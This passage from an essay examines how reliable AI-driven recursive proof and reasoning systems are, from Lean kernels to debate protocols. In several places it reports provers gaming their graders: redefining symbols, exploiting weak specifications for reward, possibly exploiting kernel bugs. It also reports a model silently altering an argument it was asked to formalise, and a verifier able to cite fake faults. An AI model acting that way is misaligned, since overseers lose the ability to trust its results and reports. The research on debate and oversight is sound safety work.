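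| Memory corruption, fixed by August 21 | – | No |

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth the effort. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written just after the Collatz episode, he says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. The August results weaken his argument, since nanoda rejected false proofs based on several of the new faults. However, those proofs came from people who were looking for bugs and already knew the proofs were false. In none of these cases did an independent checker expose a false result that mathematicians believed.

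The calculation with several graders in the second section assumed that their mistakes were independent. A prover that hits a kernel bug by accident is very unlikely to hit a second bug in nanoda with the same proof, but someone who sets out to fool both can look for a combination that works, as the Collatz proof shows. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends partly on whether provers try to cheat. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Still, LongCat-Flash-Prover learned during training to redefine the symbols around a theorem, so a prover can learn to exploit a weakness in its grading program without being told to, and exploiting a kernel bug would earn the same reward.

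Lean's developers have responded with checkers that are themselves proved correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche is consistent, meaning that everything it accepts holds in an ordinary model of set theory. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so the argument is partly circular. For a false theorem to get through because of this, the official kernel would have to have accepted a faulty consistency proof, and con-leche would also have to accept the false theorem.

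Con-leche could also inherit faults from its compiler. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into Rust, which has a different compiler, and then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Lean now includes a command that runs a proof through the official kernel and four others. Breitner writes that con-leche was the checker the community turned to when the Riemann proof appeared.

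Con-leche can check all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but de Moura says the current way of passing proofs to outside kernels doesn't scale to projects as large as the Fermat proof. To check that proof faster, Anthropic ran nanoda with small published patches that left its logical rules unchanged.

Some failures don't reach the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with a checkmark beside it in Lean 4.33.1. Lean's developers have since fixed the fault, but it shows that a checkmark in the editor is weaker evidence than a fresh check by a separate program.

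### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Papers with a formal proof usually include a written one too. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean code often doesn't check the written proof, although readers naturally assume it does. They gave ChatGPT an incorrect argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to turn the argument into Lean, ChatGPT corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof, so the compiled code did not reveal the error in the written argument.

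They then compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean version and described two differences. One is in a lemma about a function F on a two-dimensional torus and the solution φ of an equation involving F. The written proof bounds the first m derivatives of φ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean version needs m + 5.

The extra derivative comes from how each proof sums an infinite series. Both split the functions into waves, each with a frequency k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency k has a size of at most about (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Solving the equation can multiply that by 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by |k|ᵐ. This leaves terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³, whose sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies is finite because 3 is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses a series with power −4 instead, so it needs one more derivative.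 The weaker estimate is enough for the formal proof because F is smooth, meaning it has derivatives of every order.

The other difference is larger. To bound a term involving the fluid's pressure, the paper uses one measure of the velocity's size and cites a published theorem. The Lean proof multiplies and regroups the terms differently and avoids the cited theorem, but its bound also depends on how quickly the velocity changes from place to place. Neither bound follows directly from the other.

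Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim to have found an error in the written proof. Quanta Magazine likewise reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The check is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the singularity exists, but anyone who wants to use the paper's four-derivative estimate in another proof needs a referee to check it, because the Lean version that Bastounis and colleagues compared it with proves something weaker.

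A formal proof can differ from its draft because of how models write formal proofs. When Lean returns an error message, the model changes the proof until it compiles, and nothing in that loop rewards keeping the original argument. This helps systems such as Hilbert and Seed-Prover, since a flawed draft can still lead to a valid proof. It becomes a problem only when someone treats the formal proof as a check of the draft.

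Bastounis and colleagues also argue more broadly that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text, which a faithful translation requires, is in general harder than the halting problem. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. Their result concerns methods that must work on every possible text, so people or models can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code.

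Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't avoid the difficulty, because someone would still have to check the new translation and whether it matches the original. But models can speed up that comparison. ChatGPT took about three minutes to identify each of the two Navier–Stokes differences, and the researchers then worked through both proofs by hand.

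## Experiments where the pieces cannot be formally checked

Lean could verify the proof of the Navier–Stokes theorem because its kernel had an exact statement to check the proof against. Most work outside formal mathematics lacks such a kernel, an exact statement or both. Several groups have tested how reliable long reasoning is under those conditions.

### Programs with proofs and doubtful specifications

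Verified software keeps the kernel. A developer writes a specification, which says what a function may assume about its input and what must hold for its output, and a prover shows that the function meets it for every possible input. But the specification itself may be wrong or incomplete. This one is supposed to describe a sorting function, but it requires only that the output be in order:

```
def mySort (xs : List Int) : List Int := []

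theorem mySort_sorted (xs : List Int) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function always returns an empty list, which counts as sorted, so Lean accepts the proof. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

*Goedel-Code-Prover* applies recursive splitting to problems of this kind. Its 8-billion-parameter model picks the open goal with the most logical and program operators, splits it into lemmas, and repeats this until it has done 128 rounds or has 32 open lemmas. It then tries to prove each lemma, using Lean's error messages to revise failed proofs. It proved 62.0% of 427 tasks from three benchmarks, which range from introductory exercises to classic algorithms. The best competing system proved 23.8%, but the two systems didn't get the same amount of computation.

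The team also swapped out parts of the system on one of the benchmarks, the 189 tasks of Verina:

| Model that splits the goal | Model that proves the lemmas | Tasks proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 3 Flash, writing whole proofs | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover | 59.2% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.8% |

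Splitting raised the score far more than any change of model, although some of that gain may come from the extra rounds of search. Replacing only the splitter added about four points to the second row, replacing only the lemma prover added about five, and replacing both added 14. Neither bad splits nor weak lemma proofs can therefore explain all the remaining failures.

The system also tests each goal on random inputs, and it found counterexamples to 47 of the 427, which means that either the program or the specification was wrong. Two of the benchmarks supply specifications without programs, so the team had GPT-5.2 write the programs and then checked them by hand. Even so, 24 of the 238 resulting goals were false.

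Random testing can't find the fault in the sorting example, because that theorem is true. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan's MIT thesis, describes models that learned to exploit weak specifications. Tan used reinforcement learning to train open models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier relies on automated solvers. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models weren't writing the intended programs. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work using the verifier's feedback. In that setting, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because both the tasks and the training changed, the difference between the two final scores doesn't measure how much of the first gain came from exploiting weak specifications.

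The thesis also tests a recursive agent in Lean, initially based on Hilbert. With the same underlying model, the agent solved 69.2% of a pilot set, compared with 46.2% for repairing whole proofs. On Verina, it solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. The agent also had components for revising proofs and abandoning unproductive branches, so splitting may not explain the whole gain. Results were weak on tasks from a real cryptography library.

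A program that could recognise a good split would be useful where nothing can check the pieces. Goedel-Code-Prover scores splits in proofs about programs, favouring lemmas with fewer operators than the goal. On Verina, a randomly chosen proved task scored better than a randomly chosen unproved one about 90% of the time. The team also scored human-written splits of ten Mathlib theorems, and all ten scored zero, so a useful lemma in pure mathematics need not look simpler than the theorem.

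### Proofs in English

The strongest evidence that long reasoning can be correct without a formal checker comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in English and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, as the students did, without search engines or mathematical software. Three former medalists graded its proofs. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a Gemini model that also kept to the time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students' but did not review the system itself. On the same problems, Seed-Prover earned 30 points after three days in Lean.

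The steps in these proofs must have been very reliable. If each of the five proofs had 50 steps that could go wrong, and each step had a 99% chance of being right, all 250 would be right only about 8% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 78%.

Those figures describe the finished proofs, and both models did a lot of work before submitting them. Gemini explored several solutions in parallel and combined them. Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of solving. The results show that checking doesn't have to be formal, but they don't show that long reasoning works without any checking, because the models may have found and fixed many mistakes before submitting their proofs. Performance has improved since then. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths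 Olympiad*, reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored all 42 points in July 2026.

### A trained verifier

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) trained a verifier for English proofs on examples that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and predicts the score. Rewarding correct predictions leaves a loophole, because the verifier can predict the right score while listing faults that aren't there. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults are real and justify the score. With these judgements included in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself.

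The team then trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. Before this training, the generator tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The reward therefore depended partly on how accurately the generator assessed its own work, so it received a higher reward for admitting a mistake than for hiding it.

On the hardest problems, the system works as follows:

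1. It writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 reports.
2. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight reports, preferring reports that found a fault.
3. It writes a revised proof from each pair and adds it to the pool.
4. It repeats the second and third steps up to 16 times, or stops when a proof passes all 64 checks.

Experts graded the final proofs. DeepSeek's system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The problems had been public for months when DeepSeek released the model, so the model may have seen some solutions. The verifier seems to have worked well, since the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. When a proof was incomplete, the generator usually identified the real gaps.

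Checking a proof 64 times helps most if each check has some chance of finding the flaw. If a verifier notices a flaw 20% of the time, independently on each reading, all 64 checks would miss it about once in 1.6 million cases. But if the model doesn't understand the mathematics well enough to see the flaw, every check will miss it. DeepSeek's results suggest that such flaws were rare in its competition proofs, but they may be more common in research.

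DeepSeek's system writes and revises whole proofs, so the experiment provides little evidence about recursion. It isolates the effect of replacing a kernel with a good grader. DeepSeek also used the verifier and meta-verifier to label training data, and these models entirely replaced human graders in the last two rounds of training.

### Research problems and the graders' mistakes

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests whether models can prove results that arise in research. The problems in its first batch came from the organisers' own work, and their proofs were unpublished. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes how the project became a formal benchmark. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems in the second batch, as judged by paid experts. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus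 University used the same model but let it consult several other models when it was stuck, and solved six or seven. The scores are ranges because some proofs were on the border between needing minor repairs and being wrong.

Jiang and colleagues explain that a wrong proof in the third batch could receive a negative score because reading it takes up a referee's time, while a blank answer received zero. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results, which were published in October. ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five and solved three of the other five.

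Nine out of ten is a remarkable score for English proofs of new results, but the mathematicians who contributed the problems already had solutions of at most twelve pages. The score therefore isn't evidence about arguments with thousands of dependent steps. Expert referees also judged whether the proofs were correct, whereas a system checking every piece of a much longer argument would have to use models.

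Model graders are still unreliable on research mathematics. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains that every step after a false claim can be locally valid, with nothing visibly wrong. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compares four automatic checkers on 21 proofs, 10 of them invalid. Three standard checkers repeatedly accepted some of the invalid proofs and also rejected valid ones. The fourth, which examined the proofs step by step, caught all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones. It rejected one of the other three valid proofs because a definition allowed zeros on the diagonal of a matrix, where specialists assume there are none.

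Catching all 10 invalid proofs is a good result, but the sample is too small to show that the grader is reliable enough for a long chain of reasoning. A grader that accepted 26% of invalid proofs would still have about a 5% chance of catching 10 in a row. In the earlier example with twenty leaves, a 99% chance of a correct result required a grader that accepts at most one wrong answer in 4,600. To establish that error rate with 95% confidence, the grader would have to reject about 14,000 invalid proofs without a mistake.

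Model graders still disagree with experts fairly often on olympiad proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested them on expert-graded attempts at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Their method beat the best earlier grader by 26.4% on a measure of agreement with the experts. Perfect agreement scores 1, so the earlier grader can't have scored above about 0.79.

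Evaluating a grader may itself require another model. To score its proof checker, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 mini to decide whether each error the checker reports is in the same place as a known error. A reported error can therefore be counted as correct if it identifies the right theorem, even if the reason given is wrong.

Another approach is to translate an English proof into Lean and check the translation with Lean's kernel. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that does this, tested on 137 proofs from user studies. The system rarely passed a proof that was wrong or incomplete. But it rejected 15 of the 56 proofs that experts considered fully correct, marking 11 as containing an error and four as incomplete.

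### Voting on a million moves

A system can also work without a grader by asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Earlier experiments found that leading models usually fail beyond five or six disks.

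Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, for each move. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the position from that answer to the next call. The system completed the puzzle without error.

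If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

From this formula, it is possible to work out how large a lead the whole puzzle needs:

| Chance that one answer is right | Lead needed for a 95% chance of solving the puzzle | Average answers per move |
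|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

Without voting, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish without an error about once in 10⁴⁵⁶ attempts. A modest number of votes greatly raises the chance of an error-free run, and the lead an answer needs to win the vote grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

The puzzle is unusually well suited to voting, though. Every prompt contains the same rule, which is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The rule already supplies the plan, so there is no risk of a bad split. Each step has exactly one right answer, which is short enough for a program to count identical votes. The output is just the list of moves, so there is nothing to assemble. The experiment isolates errors at the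 leaves and shows that voting can remove them when they are rare and mostly independent.

The errors weren't completely independent even here. The system needed 18 votes to decide move 10,241. Two of the competing answers moved disk 13 onto disk 14, which the model had mistaken for the top disk of its stack when it was the bottom one. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted answers were signs of confusion, and they reduced such shared mistakes by discarding those answers.

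Voting lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is more popular than the right one. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes and a single wrong answer gets the rest, voting until one answer leads by three selects the right one 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten reduces that to less than 2%. A plausible false lemma could easily attract such a majority, and a system that relied on voting would accept it and build on it.

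Meyerson and colleagues also ran a small test where the models had to find the splits themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and this repeated up to a fixed depth. Agents also voted on the answers to the smallest problems and on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and reached its 95% target with six-digit numbers. This is closer to what a recursive prover does, but there are well-known ways to split a multiplication, and every piece still has one right answer.

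### Questions with no fixed answer

Researchers began studying how people divide up less well-defined questions before language models could do much of the work. Ought, a nonprofit research lab, studied factored cognition, the idea behind HCH that people might solve hard problems in small pieces, with each person seeing only a little of the whole. Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes an experiment in which each participant judged one step of a short, structured argument for a claim about a movie review, without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants identified some bad arguments by finding a step implausible. But they often disagreed about whether the same step was valid, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments of only a few steps. The experimenters had prepared the arguments in advance, so the errors came mainly from judging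 the individual steps.

Ought later applied the idea to language models. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) built programs that answer questions about scientific papers through a series of smaller model calls. When a program gave a wrong answer, a person traced the mistake to the call that caused it and improved that part, often by splitting it further. Accuracy at describing the placebo used in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%, and accuracy on questions about language-processing papers rose from 38% to 69%. Both poor splits and weak leaves caused mistakes, and the method could repair either. But the person needed to know which answers were wrong, so this is weaker evidence about running a system on new questions than about developing one on questions with known answers.

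The main difficulty in OpenAI's work on summarizing novels was combining the section summaries. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to summarize short sections, then to summarize the summaries until it had one for the whole book. People could judge each piece without reading the entire novel. The results matched the quality of human summaries for only about 5% of books. The others often contained the important events but read like a list. Even when every section summary is accurate, the whole can miss what connects the events, because the model summarizes each chapter without information about what will matter later.

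More recent systems let the model choose how to split the task. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) have a model write code that searches a long text, divides it and sends the pieces to further model calls. This worked on texts up to about a hundred times longer than the model could read at once. The test questions had reference answers, so the result is strong evidence that splitting helps a model find and combine information, but weaker evidence that it helps with judgement. *Beyond Outlining* (2025) applies recursive planning to stories and technical reports and reports better scores than earlier writing systems on automatic measures. Those measures have the same weakness as other model graders, so higher scores may reflect the graders' biases rather than better writing.

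Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on the kind of open-ended work its staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that human graders compared the work with the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data center.

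Epoch's results show problems that a recursive system would have to solve, but not whether splitting the tasks would have helped, because Epoch didn't test such a system. On research tasks, the models mostly reused existing ideas, which would limit the plans they could propose. They relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, which is a large part of assembling a research report. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a system that used them to grade its own pieces would tend to keep work that a person would have sent back.

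## Why the result may or may not carry over to open-ended tasks

Formal theorem proving gives a recursive system five things that most other work lacks:

1. Someone writes down the exact goal before the work starts.
2. A program checks that the subgoals together imply the goal.
3. A program checks each leaf cheaply and never accepts a wrong answer.
4. The statement of each subgoal contains its full meaning, so a prover needs no other context to work on it.
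5. A failed attempt costs only computing time, and the system can try again.

Each can be missing separately, with different consequences. Suppose the council of a city with 100,000 renting households asks a recursive system of language models how to make housing more affordable over the next ten years. The planner model proposes allowing four-storey apartment buildings on lots where the city now permits only detached houses. It then calls other models to predict how many homes owners would build, how those homes would affect rents, whom the construction would displace, and what the extra pipes and schools would cost. A final model call combines the answers into a recommendation.

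### A housing question without a checker

The council hasn't said what "affordable" means. Suppose the planner chooses the share of renting households that spend more than 30% of their income on rent, which is now 40%, or 40,000 households. If rising rents drive 5,000 of those households out of the city and richer tenants replace them, the share falls to 35%. The measure has improved although nobody's rent has gone down. Choosing this measure is the same kind of mistake as misformalizing a theorem, and it carries into every later step because the other models take the measure as given. A careful reader could catch this mistake, but some choices have no correct answer. Lower rents, for instance, help tenants at the expense of landlords. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann notes that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences.

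In an open-ended task such as writing a housing policy report, no formal checker confirms that the answers to the subquestions support the recommendation. For example, a system might correctly predict that owners would build 6,000 homes but never ask how many cheap old houses they would tear down. If they would tear down 2,500, the city gains only 3,500 homes. Lean reports an open goal when a proof sketch omits a case, but nothing would flag this omission, so the report could reach the wrong conclusion even if every statement supporting it were true.

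*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a similar problem in experiments where two people defended opposite answers to a physics question before a judge. A debater could mislead the judge using only correct claims. Their remedy lets the opponent challenge the step from the claims to the conclusion as a separate question, which works only if the opponent notices the flaw in that step. Work on AI agents also suggests that checking the parts isn't enough. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), one study of agents that carry out transactions found that blocking most individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

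Some of the leaves are easy to check. A program can count the lots that the new rule covers, and anyone can look up the current height limit. But nobody will know for ten years whether the forecast of 6,000 homes was right. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) explains that the rules of a formal system define everything that matters to a proof in it, whereas a model of a housing market has to match an actual city. A simulation trained on data from other cities doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone has to check the simulation too. In practice, a person or a model would grade the forecast, and the system would accept some wrong answers.

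A sub-answer can also be misread when it is combined with others. Suppose one model reports that the plan would "lower rents by 4%", meaning 4% below what they would be without the plan, and the model writing the recommendation takes this to mean 4% below today's rents. If rents would otherwise rise by 20% over the decade, tenants would pay about 15% more than now (1.20 × 0.96 = 1.152), not the 4% less given in the recommendation. Each model's work is reasonable on its own, so a grader who read their answers separately might pass both. A Lean lemma would have to specify which rents were being compared.

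To deal with ambiguity, Barnes and Christiano suggest saving a copy of a debater when it makes a claim, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. Translating the claims into formal code might also help, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that models usually get the syntax right and make mistakes in meaning much more often. A proof about the wrong formula would give the council false confidence.

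Finally, a city can't easily undo ten years of construction, whereas a failed proof attempt does no harm. The system could easily write the report a thousand times, but that helps only if someone can tell which version is best. Real evidence arrives late and is hard to interpret, since interest rates and employment also affect rents. A trial in one district would give earlier feedback, but it would still take several years, and the results might not hold for the whole city.

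The tasks in the previous section fall between these two extremes:

| Task | Exact goal | Check that the pieces fit | Check of each piece | Self-contained pieces | Cheap retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem in Lean | Yes | Sound | Sound | Yes | Yes |
| Verified program | Yes, but it may omit something the user wants | Sound | Sound | Yes | Yes |
| Olympiad proof in English | Yes | Grader | Grader | Mostly | Yes |
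| Towers of Hanoi by voting | Yes | Not needed | Vote | Yes | Yes |
| Housing advice | No | Reader's judgement | For some pieces | No | For the report, not for the policy |

The English proofs and the Towers of Hanoi show that a system can succeed on some tasks without a sound checker. But both tasks had an exact goal and were easy to retry, so neither is much evidence that a system could do the same for the housing report.

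### When nobody can find the flaw

In HCH, Christiano's scheme of people who delegate questions to copies of themselves, each person combines the answers they get back into a new one, and nobody checks whether it follows from them. Iterated amplification trains models to imitate this tree of delegation, as Beth Barnes explains in an AXRP podcast interview (2021), so the next model can learn a mistake made in combining answers during the previous round.

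Finding such a mistake could mean checking every question in the tree. If each question splits into three and the tree goes ten levels deep, that is 88,573 questions. If errors occurred independently at the 1.2% rate found in MechMath's Putnam subgoals, a tree of 1,000 questions that needed every answer to be right would be correct about once in 175,000 attempts.

Barnes and Christiano found that a debater can build an argument that both sides know is wrong, though neither can find the faulty step. They call this an obfuscated argument, and better graders may not solve the problem.

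Take the false claim that 91 is prime. There is a way to refute it without finding a factor. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2 to the power p − 1 by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime. Now suppose someone defends the claim by splitting it in two:

- No whole number from 2 to 5 divides 91.
- No whole number from 6 to 9 divides 91.

The split is valid because a number that isn't prime always has a divisor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root, which here is about 9.5, so one of the two statements must be false. With a number this small, a few divisions show that it is the second, since 7 × 13 = 91. Barnes and Christiano's version uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. Mathematicians can easily show that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A critic who knows that the argument is wrong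 can only guess which half contains the mistake. The defender then splits that half, and the critic has to guess again.

Someone defending a false statement F can pick a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then claim both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Splitting both claims in a similar way gives four statements, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and a judge who examines 50 at random has less than a 5% chance of finding the false one.

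In the housing report, suppose the planner claims that the sewers in all 50 districts are sound enough to serve the new apartments. The city's engineer knows there is a leak somewhere because less water reaches the treatment plant than homes send into the sewers. But each district's claim looks plausible, and testing one means digging up streets. If only one district has a leak, inspecting five of them has a 10% chance of finding it. Inspecting all 50 would find the leak, but then the city wouldn't need the planner's argument.

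The judge can't reject every argument that a critic calls flawed, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct one. Barnes and Christiano also wrote honest arguments for their physics questions. These already had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to side with the honest debater. Thirty independent claims that are each 99% likely have only a 74% chance of all being true. So when one side calls a long argument probably sound and the other insists it has a hidden flaw, the judge may have no way to tell who is right.

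Lean provers often work from proof sketches that contain a false subgoal, but they don't need to identify it, because it never gets a proof. In a debate or an HCH tree, a person may accept a false leaf claim because it can seem just as likely as the true ones.

We still don't know how often this happens with AI systems. Barnes and Christiano found that human debaters could often construct such arguments, but hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could spot the flaws. They concluded that a judge should trust an argument only if it is small enough for the judge to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't overturn it. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

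### Debate with an estimator

The main reason to hope the result carries over is that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. A council member who couldn't have written the housing report can see the problem as soon as someone asks about demolished houses. In a debate between two AI systems, the critic is supposed to lead the judge to the weak point. If the argument is a tree with three branches per question and ten levels, the judge might follow a single path of ten steps instead of reading 59,049 leaves. This matters because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a model may know an answer through reasoning that is far too long to write out in steps a person can judge. But the critic has to know which path to take, and in an obfuscated argument it can't tell.

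Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the critic doesn't need to find the flaw. It works as follows:

1. One system, the prover, answers the question. The other, the estimator, says how likely the answer is to be right.
2. The prover splits the question into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each.
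3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim. The prover gains if the estimator's numbers turn out to be inconsistent in the direction it predicted, and loses if they are off in the other direction.
5. When the claim is small enough, a human judges it.

In the example of the 50 sewers, if both systems know that exactly one leaks, the estimator can consistently give each sewer a 98% chance of being sound and the claim that all 50 are sound no chance at all. To win a large reward, the prover has to pick a district where the estimate is badly wrong, but it doesn't know where the leak is. In 49 cases out of 50 it picks a sound sewer, where the estimate was only two percentage points too low. The prover then earns almost nothing for its false argument, even though nobody found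 the leak.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator needs only somewhat more computation than the prover to hold off a dishonest prover in this way. The proof assumes that the problem splits, level by level, into claims that people can judge, and that those judgements are correct. For an honest prover to win, it must know the answer to every subclaim it might have to defend, and its argument must be stable, which means that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. More exactly, if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

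In the paper's example of a stable argument, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. With 30 studies, five of the 20 favourable ones, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. Advice based on what happened to rents in many similar cities could be stable in the same way. A claim that needs all of its subclaims to be true is much more fragile. Its ρ equals the number of subclaims, so an honest report that all 50 sewers are sound has a ρ of 50 if it makes the claim in one step.

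With a low limit on ρ, the debate rejects both the honest and the dishonest sewer report because it can't distinguish them. Raising the limit lets honest arguments of this kind win, but by a tiny margin. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρ to the power of the number of levels. With five levels, that is about a thousand debates for a ρ of 4 and a hundred thousand for a ρ of 10. At least this failure is safe, because the protection against dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability or the prover's knowledge.

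The work required also rises steeply with the number of subclaims per step, because the estimator has to cover every combination of true and false answers. One factor in the bound is 2 to the power of 3q for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. A real debate about the sewers would therefore have to divide the districts over several steps, with only a few subclaims in each.

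The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so an individual verdict can still be wrong. The theorem also shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to find one. The procedure in the proof needs the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run it. Training would have to find the estimator some other way, and experiments would have to test whether it can. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

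Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debates use Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for subclaims that rest on uncertain evidence. On the housing question, a program could count the lots and models could debate the studies of rents, but engineers would still have to inspect the sewers and the council would still have to decide what it means by "affordable".

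### Formal models of the world

Another response is to make more real-world tasks formally checkable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes giving an AI system a mathematical model of the world it acts in, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system stays within those limits. For the housing plan, the model might contain a range of possible migration and building rates, and the verifier might have to prove that the plan has at most a 5% chance of displacing more than 2,000 households. A recursive prover could then split that claim into subgoals, much as it does with a theorem.

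Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson raises a more basic objection, that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers verified that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. By one analysis, about 80% of the risk that a Mars mission fails comes from sources other than software. Dickson also doubts that anyone can build good enough models of living things. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

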